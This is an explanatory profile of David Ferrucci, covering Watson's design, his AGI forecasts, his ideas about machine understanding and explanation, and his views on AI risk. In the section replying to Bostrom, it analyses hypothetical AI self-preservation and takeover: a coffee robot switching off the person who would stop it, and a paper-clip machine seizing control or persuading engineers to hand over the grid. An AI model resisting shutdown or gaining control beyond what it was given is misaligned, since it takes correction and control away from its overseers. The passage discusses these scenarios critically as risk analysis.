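# David Ferrucci on when general AI will arrive and how dangerous it is

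## Ferrucci's work since Watson, and what he means by understanding

David Ferrucci is an American computer scientist who led the IBM team that built Watson. In 2011, Watson beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* Interviewers have since asked him many times when machines will match people and how dangerous they will be then. General AI, or AGI, means a machine that can learn and reason across most subjects about as well as a person. Superintelligence means a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity never recovers.

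Ferrucci has given his views in several interviews, the fullest of which is a chapter in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of conversations with AI researchers. He then appeared on two podcasts, TWIML AI's *Are We Being Honest About How Difficult AI Really Is?* (May 2019) and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Ferrucci* (October 2019). Kellogg Insight's *David Ferrucci*, an author page at the business school where he teaches part-time, lists an article and a podcast from 2023, when ChatGPT was new. He described his career in Life Stories' *David Ferrucci Interview* (2024), and since March 2026 he has co-hosted *Architecting the AI Enterprise* (2026), a podcast from Unqork, where he now works.

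Ferrucci studied biology and was preparing for medical school when he switched to computer science. He joined IBM in 1985 and quit about two years later, when the company was cancelling its AI projects. After earning a doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, he returned to IBM, where he ran Watson from its start in 2006. According to the Center for Global Enterprise's *Dave Ferrucci, Ph.D*, he left in 2012 for the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. In 2015, with Bridgewater as a partner, he founded Elemental Cognition to build software that could read, converse and explain itself. The company later combined language models with formal reasoning. In December 2024 the Center for Global Enterprise, a non-profit that studies business management, launched the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI with Ferrucci in charge. He then became chief technology and AI officer at Unqork, which sells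 large companies a platform for building their own software. The exact date is unclear, but in October 2025 Unqork listed him among its appointments of the past year.

Ferrucci has long worked on explainable AI. MIT Technology Review's *David Ferrucci*, a speaker biography from 2022, describes Elemental Cognition as building AI that people understand and trust. The Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI advertises correct answers with clear, logical explanations. In IT Digest's *UnqorkAI Ends the Chaos of Enterprise AI Code Sprawl*, a product announcement, Ferrucci says that language models alone have reliability problems and that Unqork's new product solves them. His warnings about machines that cannot explain themselves therefore match his business interests. His conviction seems to be older than the companies, as his master's project in the 1980s was a program that represented knowledge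 explicitly and did some limited logical reasoning with it, but he has also had a commercial interest in it since 2015.

### Watson and its confidence estimates

Ferrucci told the Unqork podcast that before Watson, research groups' programs for answering factual questions got around 35% right, on questions much simpler than a *Jeopardy!* clue, and were poor at predicting which of their answers were right. Watson eventually got about 75% right.

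Those two figures come from different tests, and the gap between them probably understates what his team did. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that IBM's earlier system scored about 33% in a standard research evaluation but only 13% on 500 *Jeopardy!* clues. The team had spent just four weeks adapting it and say more tuning would have helped, but 13% is still a fairer starting point than 35%.

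The clues were hard because many were quirky or indirect, and no single method could handle them all. In an essay about the project, Ferrucci (2013) says the team worked on the assumption that there would be no "silver bullet". They wrote many competing algorithms and used statistical machine learning to determine how much to rely on each.

Watson first analysed the clue's grammar and looked for a word that indicated the type of answer, such as "city" or "author". It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and literary works, with no connection to the web, and produced several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter cut these to about 100. Watson gathered more evidence for each remaining candidate, and over 50 scoring programs rated that evidence. One might count the words that a passage shared with the clue, while another checked whether the dates were possible.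 Finally, a model trained on old questions with known answers combined the scores into a ranking and a confidence estimate, which is the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

*Building Watson* works through a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. Watson finds a sentence saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Programs that match words give "Ford" and "Nixon" almost the same score, because both names appear in the sentence with the right date. A program that compares the logical structure of the clue and the sentence scores Nixon higher, because the clue asks who received the pardon. So Watson was doing more than matching words, though it could still go badly wrong. An early version, asked what had ended in 1918 and earned an exclamation point in the *New York Times* headlines, answered "a sentence" instead of World War I.

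The confidence estimate mattered as much as the answers, because *Jeopardy!* players lose money for wrong answers. If a player has probability *p* of getting a clue worth *v* dollars right, the average gain from answering is *pv* − (1 − *p*)*v* = (2*p* − 1)*v*, which is positive when *p* is above one half. This calculation leaves out the other players and the state of the game. Ferrucci says Watson would buzz in at lower confidence when it needed to catch up.

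Even a mediocre question-answering system can be much more accurate on the questions it answers if it answers only when its confidence is high. Ferrucci and colleagues describe a system that gets 40% of all questions right. If its confidence estimates were perfect and it answered only the 50 questions in every 100 with the highest confidence, it would get 40 of those 50 right, or 80%. If its confidence estimates were useless, it would stay at 40% however few questions it answered. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of the clues and get about 85% of those right. Winners of past games had typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. The comparison is rough because the winners could answer only when they beat their opponents to the buzzer.

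These tests, on more than 2,000 clues the team had held back, are better evidence than the famous match. Ferrucci told Life Stories that he had estimated a 25% to 30% chance of losing the match.

Judging from the interviews, Ferrucci is proudest that Watson's confidence was well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer at 70% confidence, it was right about 70% of the time. Calibration is useful, but it isn't enough for deciding when to buzz. A system that put 40% on every question and got 40% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, so Watson's estimates also had to separate the good answers from the bad. Ferrucci attaches the 70% claim to a particular set of questions, so it would not automatically carry over to, say, hospital records.

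IBM's customers were used to ordinary business software, in which a Social Security number brings up the right name every time, and they expected the same of Watson. On the Unqork podcast, Ferrucci recalls that people liked the way Watson weighed rival answers until it was time to deploy it. Then they wanted to know why it was not right 100% of the time, and he remembers being told to stop talking about probability. Their expectation was reasonable for work like accounting, where there is usually an exact answer and a procedure that finds it. A program that is right 70% of the time is worse than that procedure. But nobody had an exact procedure for answering open-ended questions from ordinary text, so the choice there was between an answer with a reliable probability attached and an answer without one.

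A probability doesn't explain why Watson favoured an answer, but its developers could also see which kinds of evidence had supported it. When Watson was asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple search scores favoured Bolivia, because a border dispute had often put it in the news. Watson ranked Argentina higher, and the breakdown of its scores showed that this was due to geography, supporting passages and the reliability of the sources. The breakdown gave developers much more information than a figure such as 70%, but it was still some way short of what Ferrucci came to mean by an explanation.

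### Perception, control and knowing

Ferrucci told Ford that Watson had taught him the limits of purely statistical methods. He divides AI into perception, which is recognising things; control, which is doing things; and knowing, which is building the conceptual models that people use to communicate and to develop theories. In 2018 he thought that perception, such as speech and image recognition, and control, as in drones and driverless cars, were improving very quickly. He thought knowing lagged behind, and said that computers were not even close to talking fluently about what they had read.

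Part of his explanation was about data. People can label a million pictures as "cat" or "not cat" and mostly agree on the labels, and a neural network can learn from the result. There was no comparable collection of stories paired with their meanings, and readers of the same novel will disagree about what it means. Ferrucci said that a network might learn to get from a text to its meaning if it had enough of the right data, but that nobody had the data or knew how much it would take. He said this several years before ChatGPT, and has since called large language models (neural networks that learn to produce language from very large amounts of text) elegant and powerful learners.

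By "understanding", Ferrucci means having a model of a subject that one can explain, defend, correct and apply elsewhere. To test the last of these, Elemental Cognition would have its system read a simple story about soccer and then check whether it could use what it had learned to make sense of a lacrosse or basketball game.

The other parts of the definition involve another person. In Ferrucci's account, language is only a way to convey the model in a speaker's head. Two people who want to understand each other have to question each other and respond until their models roughly agree. When Ford remarked that no machine understood what a cat is in the way a person does, Ferrucci partly agreed, but pointed out that he and Ford could also argue about what a cat is.

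### Extrapolating and giving reasons

Ferrucci thinks people reason in two different ways. Someone who sees a run of numbers may say the next one is 5 based on where the trend seems to be going. This is statistical inference, which means drawing a conclusion about one case from what usually happened in similar cases. The same person might instead say "the answer is 5 because..." and give a logical or causal model. The strictest form of this is deductive reasoning, in which each step follows from stated facts and rules about the case itself.

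Ferrucci says that people both extrapolate and reason carefully, and he regards both as useful. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he suggested that extrapolation comes more naturally because it is quick and helps an animal survive, while careful reasoning takes training. He values giving reasons because other people can examine and correct them. When a colleague lays out the steps, somebody can find a faulty one and fix it, but a colleague who can offer only a good record and a feeling gives others nothing to argue with and little to learn from.

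Ferrucci gave Fridman the example of an employee who recommends launching a product but, when asked why, says only that it feels right. Even if the employee has been right before, a manager about to stake the company on the decision will want a better explanation. He said that someone who predicts well but cannot explain how comes across as a savant or a kind of alien intelligence. He concluded that understanding is "ultimately a social concept", because thinkers have to convince other people that their thinking makes sense.

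Fridman was not so sure, and said that people who explain themselves are often just telling a persuasive story, which may not describe how they reached their answer. Ferrucci replied that even a mathematical proof has to convince other mathematicians. That seems true, but I don't think it fully answers the objection, because a bad argument can convince a community, and a fluent speaker can give excellent reasons that had nothing to do with their decision. Passing the social test is weak evidence of understanding unless the listeners can also check the steps. The soccer test gives stronger evidence, because a charming explanation of soccer does not help anyone follow lacrosse.

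Ferrucci's best illustration is about his daughter. When she was seven, she read in a science book that electricity is energy created in different ways, such as by water flowing over turbines. The book then asked how electricity is produced. She saw that "produced" meant the same as "created" and that she could copy out the phrase about water and turbines. But she told her father that although she could answer the question, she had no idea what electricity was or how anyone produced it. They talked until she understood it better.

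Ferrucci told Ford that most language AI of the time worked more or less as she had when she matched the words. Unlike those systems, she knew she had not understood. Knowing that is different from estimating, as Watson did, how likely an answer is to be correct. She could have been 99% sure that her teacher would mark the answer correct, and been right, but still have had no model of electricity to explain or to use on the next problem. Ferrucci took her dissatisfaction as a sign of intelligence, though he admitted that he might be biased.

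## His forecasts for general AI in 2018 and 2019

In 2018 Ferrucci expected machines to get past matching words soon. In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, he predicts that "in three to five years" people will see a computer system that can teach itself to understand, in something like the way a human mind does. The film came out in April 2018, so this means about 2021 to 2023. He attaches no conditions, though the film cuts between so many speakers that he had little room for them.

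Ford quoted the forecast back to him in *Architects of Intelligence*, said it sounded like AGI and asked whether he really meant it. Ferrucci called it "a very aggressive timeline" and said he was probably wrong. He still thought people could see such a machine "within the next decade or so" (about 2028), and he ruled out a wait of 50 or 100 years.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in October 2019, Fridman asked when there would be a system that Ferrucci would be comfortable calling AGI. Ferrucci said he would only be guessing, because so much depended on money, talent and incentives. He considered 10 years and 20 years, and settled on "probably closer to a 20-year thing". That would be about 2039, though any date after 2034 is closer to 20 years than to 10. He agreed with Fridman that it would not take several hundred years.

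Ferrucci had put a figure on his chance of losing the *Jeopardy!* match, but he gave no probability for any of these dates.

### Whether he changed his mind

He clearly backed down between the film and his interview with Ford. Both forecasts are about a machine that learns to understand, but he allowed about five more years in the one he gave Ford.

The change in his forecast before he spoke to Fridman is harder to explain. Ford did his interviews between February and August 2018, so the date moved by about eleven years in less than two years. Ferrucci may have been answering a different question, since Ford had quoted a forecast about understanding and Fridman asked about AGI by name. A machine could understand what it reads and still be unable to drive or mow a lawn.

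This probably explains only part of the gap. Ferrucci told Ford that perception and control would improve "in leaps and bounds", and he told Fridman that machines would outpace people at various physical and predictive tasks. He expected shared understanding to be the hard part. If it arrived last, AGI should have followed soon afterwards.

Ferrucci told Ford what people "could" see within a decade, but he told Fridman what was "probably" the case, and someone can believe that a thing could happen in ten years while thinking twenty more likely. He also sounded less sure of the method in 2019. He had told Ford that "we do know how to do it", but when Fridman asked how to get a computer to explain its reasoning well, he was not sure that anyone had a recipe. He already had some doubts in 2018, when he told Ford that he did not know how to get the necessary information with a neural network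 alone. On balance he seems to have become more cautious, but by less than the eleven years between the two forecasts.

A quotation at the head of Ford's chapter makes the 2018 forecast look bolder than it was. In it, Ferrucci appears to say that people know how to build "[AGI]". In the interview itself he says "it", just after talking about developing "that understanding side". When Ford asked whether Elemental Cognition was an AGI company, Ferrucci answered that the company was building an intelligence that could learn, read and understand by itself. He gives no date in the interview for AGI under that name.

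### Ford's survey

Ford also asked each of his 23 interviewees for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Five declined, and most of the other 18 wanted to stay anonymous. Ford names only the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200. The mean of the 18 answers is 2099 and the median is about 2093.

Ferrucci may have been one of the five who declined. If he did answer, he gave Ford an even-odds date of 2036 or later for AGI, because the only earlier guess on the list, 2029, was Kurzweil's. He would have given that date in the same conversation in which he said that a machine that understands could arrive in a decade or so, and his answer to Fridman a year later would hardly have been a change.

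Either way, Ferrucci was more optimistic than most of this group. Fifteen of the 18 guesses are later than 2039, and 14 of them are at least 50 years away, a wait he had ruled out. Ford points out that his group was pessimistic compared with other surveys, most of which had more participants and gave dates between 2040 and 2050. Ferrucci's 2039 is close to those. The comparison is loose because Ford asked for the year by which general AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and Ferrucci never said how likely his dates were.

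### Why he thought the date depended on money

Ferrucci told Ford that "three to five years" was a way of saying that people had an idea how to build such a machine, but still had to invest in the right approach and do the engineering. He would have given a different estimate for something that seemed possible but that he had no idea how to achieve.

He had made the same kind of bet when he took on *Jeopardy!*, promising results in three to five years. The team took four. A colleague told him that question answering would need its own equivalent of Maxwell's equations, the laws that unified electricity and magnetism. Ferrucci replied that if they needed such a discovery, they were finished. He planned to combine existing techniques, see where the combination failed and fix it.

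However, Watson is a weaker precedent than it looks. Ferrucci decided at the start that the machine would not understand language, because he knew how hard that was and wanted to finish on time. His team's success shows how much good engineering can do without solving the problem of understanding. The team also had thousands of old clues with known answers, so they could measure their progress.

He did have an outline of how a machine might learn to understand. He told Fridman that people interpret events through "frameworks", sets of basic ideas about a kind of situation. Someone reading about a political quarrel asks who the people are, what they want, what resources they have and how much power they have over one another. Ferrucci thought the frameworks were finite, even though the details of the world are practically endless. A machine could use neural networks to find patterns in what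 it read, connect the patterns to frameworks, and ask a person for help when it could not see why something made sense. In an interview with O'Reilly, a technology publisher, he compared this to a trainee who reads the material and keeps asking an expert questions until the trainee can answer customers' questions too.

Fridman objected that common sense is like an onion, because researchers who try to give a robot some basic ability keep finding more knowledge underneath. Ferrucci thought a machine could learn much of this from examples, just as people expected dropped things to fall long before they understood gravity. He admitted that the machine would still have to learn the theory and connect it to the examples. That connection, which would make the machine's knowledge explainable, is the vaguest part of his plan.

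He told Ford that most of the money was going into purely statistical machine learning, which was fashionable and paid off quickly. He was trying to raise funds for the other technology he thought understanding required. In May 2019 he discussed with TWIML AI what commitments and investments even modest levels of understanding would take. He had an obvious interest in this argument, since his own company was looking for the money. The argument also makes his forecast hard to test, because if 2028 passes without such a machine, he can say that investors backed the wrong approach, and he never said how much money would have been enough.

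### Why he doubted the incentives

When he spoke to Fridman, Ferrucci doubted that anyone had a strong reason to pay for general AI. Businesses pay for techniques that solve particular problems, and he expected this to produce better and better machines for particular tasks. He thought nobody had a comparable reason to build a machine that shares human understanding, partly because people could not agree on what that meant, which made it hard to create an incentive.

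Getting started was also a problem. To learn good conversation from data, a machine needs many records of people reasoning well together, and Ferrucci did not know how many existed. He admired how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had overcome a shortage of data in the board game Go by having its program play against itself. But conversation has no rule for determining whether two speakers have understood each other, as Go has for determining who has won. His own solution was to work out the structure of a good dialogue by hand, build it into a tool that people could talk to, and let the machine learn from those conversations. This works only if people want to use the tool while it is still fairly primitive, so the incentive problem arises here too.

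Fridman thought the business potential was huge and that people would come to see it. Ferrucci saw it as part of his company's mission to show them that potential through demonstrations and public challenges.

### His tests for general AI

One of the tests was Elemental Cognition's soccer story. In the version Ferrucci gave Fridman, a person who knows basketball but has never heard of soccer can start from the similarity between the goal and the hoop, and then ask how the two games differ.

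He also wanted a harder test than the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. A machine might pass by parroting. In Ferrucci's alternative, a person and a machine probe each other until the person is satisfied that they share an understanding of the subject. They should be able to work out answers together, and the machine should help the person explain and justify them. It should also notice when something it has just learned contradicts what it already knew.

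The weak point of this kind of test is the judge. Ferrucci conceded that his standard for judging someone else's intelligence depends a lot on his own intelligence, and adding more judges does not help if they are all easy to persuade. When Fridman suggested having an AI run for president, Ferrucci said that test was too easy, because people can sway voters by appealing to emotion.

His third idea, "can a machine teach you?", looks like the best of them. Ferrucci would name any topic, and the machine would learn about it and then help him understand it. An examiner could check the result by giving the student a new problem, so it would matter less whether the student was impressed. The test is still not conclusive, because a good textbook also teaches people without understanding anything. But a textbook cannot find out what a particular reader has misunderstood and explain it another way.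 Ferrucci wanted a machine that would work out a person's mental model and fit its explanation to it, so a fair version of the test would use students who are confused in different ways.

He set no pass mark for any of this and did not tie his dates to it. Anyone could see whether Watson had won, but people would have to agree on a test and a score before they could decide whether a machine had learned to understand by 2023.

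### The "super parrot"

Ferrucci thought that machines would be better than people on many measures, especially at prediction, and he was not convinced that a brain could do anything that a computer could not do in principle. He expected machines to struggle to relate to people and understand them in deeper ways. Given enough data, he said, engineers could create a "super parrot", a machine that copies human emotional responses and produces the clever language a person might use in a similar situation. Under critical questioning, it might turn out to have no logical interpretation of what it had said.

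A machine can also far outperform people at something and still be useless to them as a teacher. Ferrucci called DeepMind's success at Go a giant landmark, but asked whether the program could make him a better player, or whether he could even understand what it had found.

Fridman suggested that people might be super parrots too. Ferrucci agreed that they often behave like it, but said they are both "statistical language model machines" and capable reasoners, and a listener may not know which one they are hearing. Listeners also fill in gaps, and will interpret the same words generously if they think the speaker is a genius and harshly if they think the speaker is an idiot. This makes a super parrot hard to detect without a long and probing conversation. People's mix of parroting and reasoning also weakens the contrast between them and super parrots, because a machine that parrots some of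 the time could still be reasoning the rest of the time.

He did not say that machines would be stuck at this stage, and the company he ran hoped to get beyond it. But he thought part of the difficulty was physical, because human bodies constantly produce feelings that affect how people interpret the world, and machines have no such signals. He said the best way to get an intelligence compatible with a human one would probably be to put it in a human body. His own goal, though, was a "thought partner" for intellectual work.

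Ferrucci wondered whether people would still respond to a robot's jokes or raised eyebrows if they knew it had no feelings behind them. Fridman was confident that most people wouldn't care. Ferrucci guessed that the effect would last for a while but might fail once a deeper shared understanding became important.

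## Superintelligence, control and unexplained decisions: his views in 2018 and 2019

Ferrucci expected machines to get very good at prediction and control before they could share an understanding with people. But when Ford interviewed him for *Architects of Intelligence* and asked about the risks of superintelligence, he began with a danger that does not depend on how intelligent a machine is. He said there is cause for concern whenever people give a machine "leverage", meaning control over something that can multiply the harm from an error, a hack or a bad actor. His examples were the electrical grid, weapons and a network of driverless cars.

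### Leverage

Suppose a controller has a 1% chance of failing in any one year. If it runs the heating in a single house, a failure leaves three people cold. Now suppose an equally reliable controller runs the power supply for a town of 30,000 people, or for a region of 3 million. The average number of people affected per year rises from 0.03 for the house to 300 for the town and 30,000 for the region, although the error rate is the same.

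The average doesn't capture all of the danger. If each of the region's million houses had its own controller, failures would also affect about 30,000 people in an average year, but they would be some 10,000 small failures at different times, and the neighbours would still have heating. With one controller, nothing goes wrong in most years, and people may come to trust it completely. When it does fail, 3 million people lose power on the same day, along with the hospitals and shops they would have turned to. A hacker also has to break into only one machine instead of a million.

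Ferrucci told Ford that this has nothing specifically to do with AI, and that engineers have to design such systems with errors and cybersecurity in mind. The 2010 "flash crash" supports him. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, told Ford that trading programs wiped out more than a trillion dollars of share value in a few minutes. Some were complicated learning systems, but others were fairly simple.

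AI does matter to leverage in one way: a machine that can replace human operators removes a limit on how much harm one person can do with a system. Russell's warning about autonomous weapons illustrates this. If every armed drone needs a pilot, an attacker who wants to launch ten million drones needs ten million pilots. If the drones can find and attack people by themselves, five people in a control room could launch them all. Autonomy makes little difference to an attack with ten or twenty drones, because an attacker can probably find that many pilots.

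### Machines as megaphones

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Ferrucci broadened his meaning of leverage to include too much control over anything that can hurt people socially, psychologically or intellectually as well as physically. He said marketing and political campaigns already play on people's emotions and fears, but machines are like "giant megaphones" that can amplify a message enormously and quickly tailor it to each audience's biases. He thought this was already happening on social media and found it scary.

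This harm can happen without anyone intending it. Ferrucci described how a recommendation program uses superficial features of the things a person clicks on, such as the words, length or price, to find similar things to offer. The selection doesn't depend on why the person was interested or whether the material makes sense, so someone who clicks on a false but alarming story may get a dozen more. Earlier in the interview, Ferrucci had been fairly relaxed about this, saying that such a program was neither good nor bad and that it was up to users to work out whether they needed what it showed them. That view is hard to reconcile with his later alarm, because a program that exploits people's biases weakens the judgment he was relying on them to use.

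His main remedy was education. He wanted parents and teachers to explain how easy it is to trick the brain, and how AI can make this worse or better. He hoped that a machine could analyze a political argument and show two people which assumption they disagreed about. But a machine that knew someone's biases well enough to correct them could also exploit them. Ferrucci himself worried that people who formed an emotional relationship with a machine would be more likely to believe it, even when what it said made no sense.

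### His replies to Bostrom

Ferrucci was less concerned about the dangers raised by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had written the bestseller *Superintelligence*. He attributed two scenarios to Bostrom. In one, a machine develops its own goals and decides to devastate humanity to achieve them. In the other, people give a machine a harmless goal, such as making paper clips, and it devises a complex plan with terrible side effects.

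Ferrucci said that machines have fewer incentives to pursue goals of their own, and that someone would have to program them to do so. He gave Fridman the example of a robot programmed to protect its power source, for instance by screaming or firing a laser. He thought the robot would be trivial to build, but that people might take it for an intelligent creature that wanted to survive, because they identify intelligence so closely with their own desire to survive.

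He answered the paper-clip scenario by asking why anyone would give a paper-clip machine leverage over the electrical grid, since nobody has to. He thought the solution was thoughtful design, and he ranked many other human problems above either scenario.

In his own interview with Ford, Bostrom says he worries that a machine would very competently pursue an objective that differs from what people really want, not that it would hate people or rebel against them. He also thinks a superintelligence would have little reason to replace its goals, because it would judge any new goal by the ones it already had. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips could predict that it would make fewer of them if it gave up that goal. So he and Ferrucci both doubt that a machine would suddenly adopt a new purpose.

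They disagree about what a machine would do to achieve its purpose. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to seek the same few things. If the goal lies in the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. Energy, materials and computing power are useful for almost any project, so it has a reason to acquire those too. Even the goal of making just 32 paper clips might not limit the resources it used, because after making them it could keep checking that there really were 32.

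Russell gave a simpler example in an online exchange with other researchers, the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, but the machine has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is *q*. The machine's expected reward is 1 − *q* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever *q* is above zero. If pressing the button reduced its reward by *c*, the machine would press only when *q* was greater than *c*.

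This refutes Ferrucci's first reply as he worded it, because nobody programmed the coffee machine to protect itself. A weaker version of the reply still holds, because somebody built a machine that looks for the best plan, gave it a single goal and set no penalty for harming a person.

The example does not show how common such behaviour would be. Bostrom himself says that an agent without efficient technology, or with rivals as powerful as itself, may not find extra resources worth the effort. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent with random desires would tend to choose. Such an agent would favour choices that leave less to chance and those that preserve its desires, which partly supports Bostrom. But Gallow does not think it would be more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. That is only mildly reassuring, because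 even a one-in-ten chance of a superintelligence behaving this way would be far too high.

Ferrucci's second reply is stronger. A machine that has only the control people give it cannot use the grid to make paper clips unless someone connects it to the grid. In Russell's example, this means not giving the machine the button.

However, Bostrom's paper-clip machine doesn't start out with control of the grid either. In the version he told Ford, it runs a factory. It is dumb at first, but it does the job better as it gets smarter, so the owner wants more progress. Eventually it is smart enough to work out that it could make even more paper clips by taking control away from people. Russell has a similar answer to people who say they would simply switch off a dangerous machine. He compares this to saying you can easily beat AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, at Go by just putting the pieces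 in the right places.

If machines can exploit people's biases as well as Ferrucci feared, one might persuade an engineer to connect it to the grid, and so gain control that nobody meant to give it. Ferrucci asked why anyone would hand over control, and one answer is that it often saves money. He told Ford that people were putting machines in control of more and more things, including transport, food and national security. Limiting leverage would still prevent many disasters, and it would help with errors and hackers as well as with superintelligence. But it can't be the only defence against a machine that is better than people at getting around limits.

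Russell also thinks the solution is better design, but he would start with the machine's goal. He wants machines that try to help people achieve their objectives while remaining unsure what those objectives are. If someone reaches for the off switch, such a machine has a reason to let them, because the person is probably preventing something they would not like. Russell says he can prove this in a simplified mathematical setting, but in the same mathematics that reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain about what people want.

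### The "existential risk" remark

Near the end of his interview in *Architects of Intelligence*, Ferrucci says, "There is this existential risk", but he is describing something closer to an identity crisis than to existential risk in Bostrom's sense. He goes on to say that AI will change how people think about themselves and about what makes humans unique. He asks where people's self-esteem will go if a machine can do any given task better, and wonders whether their sense of self will fall back on empathy, emotion or something more spiritual.

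Ferrucci had just called himself an optimist. He expected AI to improve creativity and living standards in ways people could not yet imagine, and he thought it was humanity's destiny to explore the nature of intelligence. That destiny would give little reason to expect things to go well, though it may be a good reason to expect people to keep building these machines. Russell also called himself an optimist, but he based this on early progress with the problem of control.

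Russell also described a slower danger, in which people hand so much of their knowledge and decision-making to machines that they can never recover it. Ferrucci had a related worry about machines that cannot explain themselves.

### When a machine has to explain itself

Ferrucci asked Ford to imagine a world in which people give up agency to machines that cannot explain their reasoning. "That sounds bad to me," he said, and asked whether Ford would want to give up agency to humans who could not explain theirs.

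Ferrucci did not always insist on an explanation, though. Fridman asked whether society would accept machines that drive cars or diagnose patients without ever explaining their failures, or would hold the technology back until it could. Ferrucci expected a mixture, and wasn't sure he had a problem with that. If driverless cars were ten times safer than human drivers but could not explain what they were doing, he said, "I don't know that I care". In a country where human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, such cars would kill 100, so waiting for cars that could explain themselves would mean 900 more deaths a year.

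Ferrucci thought people would demand explanations when a machine gave someone a longer sentence, denied them parole or picked a treatment that killed them. In his view, humans have to be able to take responsibility for such decisions. He asked whether the person who acted on the machine's answer could convince others that it was a smart decision.

Part of the difference is that some results are easier to check. Anyone can count crashes, and nearly everyone wants fewer of them. But a parole board that keeps a man in prison never finds out what he would have done outside, so its mistakes are much harder to count.

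Ferrucci's own reason was moral. Even if statistics show that men are more likely than women to be violent criminals, he said, society chooses to judge each man on what it knows about his particular situation, out of respect for the individual. This reason would still apply if a parole program made excellent predictions, because a prisoner can reasonably object to staying in prison for what other people with similar records have done.

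Medical treatment is a less clear case. Most patients want above all to get well, so if an unexplained system saved many more of them than doctors did, the argument about driverless cars would seem to apply. Ferrucci partly agreed. He told Fridman that people need studies to know how good an AI's predictions are and to compare them with what a closer look at each case would have achieved. But he objected to relying on an average when there was time for that closer look, and his main example was his own father.

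### His father's case

Ferrucci described his father's cardiac arrest on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The ambulance took a long time to arrive, and nobody resuscitated his father right away. Doctors then told Ferrucci that his father was brain dead. When he asked why, they gave him what he described as a purely statistical argument: under these conditions, with these four features, there was a 98% chance. He asked instead for a deductive argument showing from the facts of this case that his father's brain was not functioning. They said they made the decision using the statistical argument. Ferrucci refused to sign the do-not-resuscitate order. Around 24 hours later, his father was sitting up in bed with no brain damage.

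Brain death is permanent, so if Ferrucci remembers this correctly, the doctors were wrong. Doctors normally diagnose it by examining the patient, for example by testing reflexes and the ability to breathe unaided, so the kind of evidence he wanted does exist. But the doctors have not given their account, and they may have meant to describe the usual outlook after a long cardiac arrest.

Ferrucci concluded that the data behind the 98% figure did not adequately reflect the phenomenon. He may be right, but one recovery does not show it. Even if the figure was exactly right, two in every 100 such patients were not brain dead, and his father could have been one of them. To test the figure, researchers would have to follow many patients with the same four features. Even then, if doctors stopped treating a patient because of the prediction, the patient's death would seem to confirm it.

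He had a better argument, which works even if the 98% figure was right. He told the doctor that if his father was going to die anyway, they might as well do it his way. Another day of care has a cost, but nobody can reverse a death. If 100 families in this position asked for an extra day and a reliable examination, the examination would confirm the bad news for 98 of them, and the other two would get their relative back. If the extra day costs *c* and a wrongful death is a loss of *L*, checking is worthwhile when 0.02*L* is greater than *c*, which means the death would be more than 50 times as bad as the cost of the day.

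Ferrucci recognised that this would not always work. When people have to decide very quickly, he said, they have no choice but to use the statistics. That also helps to explain his exception for driverless cars, since there is no time for a discussion before a car has to brake. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that the medical system had done his father more good than harm over his lifetime.

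The people who could not give him a satisfactory explanation were human doctors following a protocol, so the story is not really evidence that machines are worse. Ferrucci conceded to Fridman that he was not sure humans make reasonable choices about parole or treatment either, because they rely on statistical hunches, biases and averages. He thought that any agent making such a decision, whether a machine or a person, was obliged to make others understand how it had reached its answer.

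### Liability and the right to an explanation

Self-driving cars that are ten times safer will still crash sometimes, and a good overall record does not determine who should pay. Ferrucci expected some disputes over who should pay to involve the designers, who might have been negligent in choosing the data used to train the car. He told Ford that governments would have to decide who is liable and what society owes to people when machines make decisions about them.

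He asked whether those people have a right to an explanation they can understand. Doctors sometimes recommend a treatment based on what happens 90% of the time. Ferrucci wondered whether a patient should be satisfied with that or could ask why the treatment made sense for them individually.

Ferrucci mostly left these questions open. Liability may be the easier one, because it does not always require an explanation. A law could make manufacturers pay for every crash their driverless cars cause, even if nobody can work out why the crash happened. This would compensate victims and give manufacturers a reason to make their cars safer, so it would fit well with his exception. It would do much less for a prisoner who has been refused parole and wants to challenge the reasons. A right to an explanation would help the prisoner more, but only if someone could check the explanation, because a machine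 that can tailor propaganda to people's biases can also tailor an explanation to them.

Ferrucci also wanted criteria for designing systems with a lot of leverage, though he did not suggest any. He didn't want to slow technology down, but he didn't want people to be too casual about controls either. He also had mixed feelings about rules that would keep machines out of certain jobs, because he wanted to help society through the transition without holding back its progress. He thought international competition made these decisions harder, since countries had to invest in AI to keep up while also thinking carefully about regulation and privacy. He told Ford that the world would need more thoughtful and knowledgeable leaders to make them, and joked that maybe they would need AI for that.

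## Language models and AI agents: his views from 2023 to 2026

Ferrucci spoke at an online debate about AGI a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He had been experimenting with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. New Savanna's *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022) quotes him comparing this to exploring a new planet, but he found it "ultimately unsatisfying" because the model gave output without the reasons for it. He still expected such systems, given enough data, to start reflecting what people consider common sense. According to VentureBeat's *What we learned about AI and deep learning in 2022*, he wanted instead to build a system in which machine learning would propose hypotheses, a store of explicit knowledge would rank them, and a reasoning program would work through the best ones and explain its inferences.

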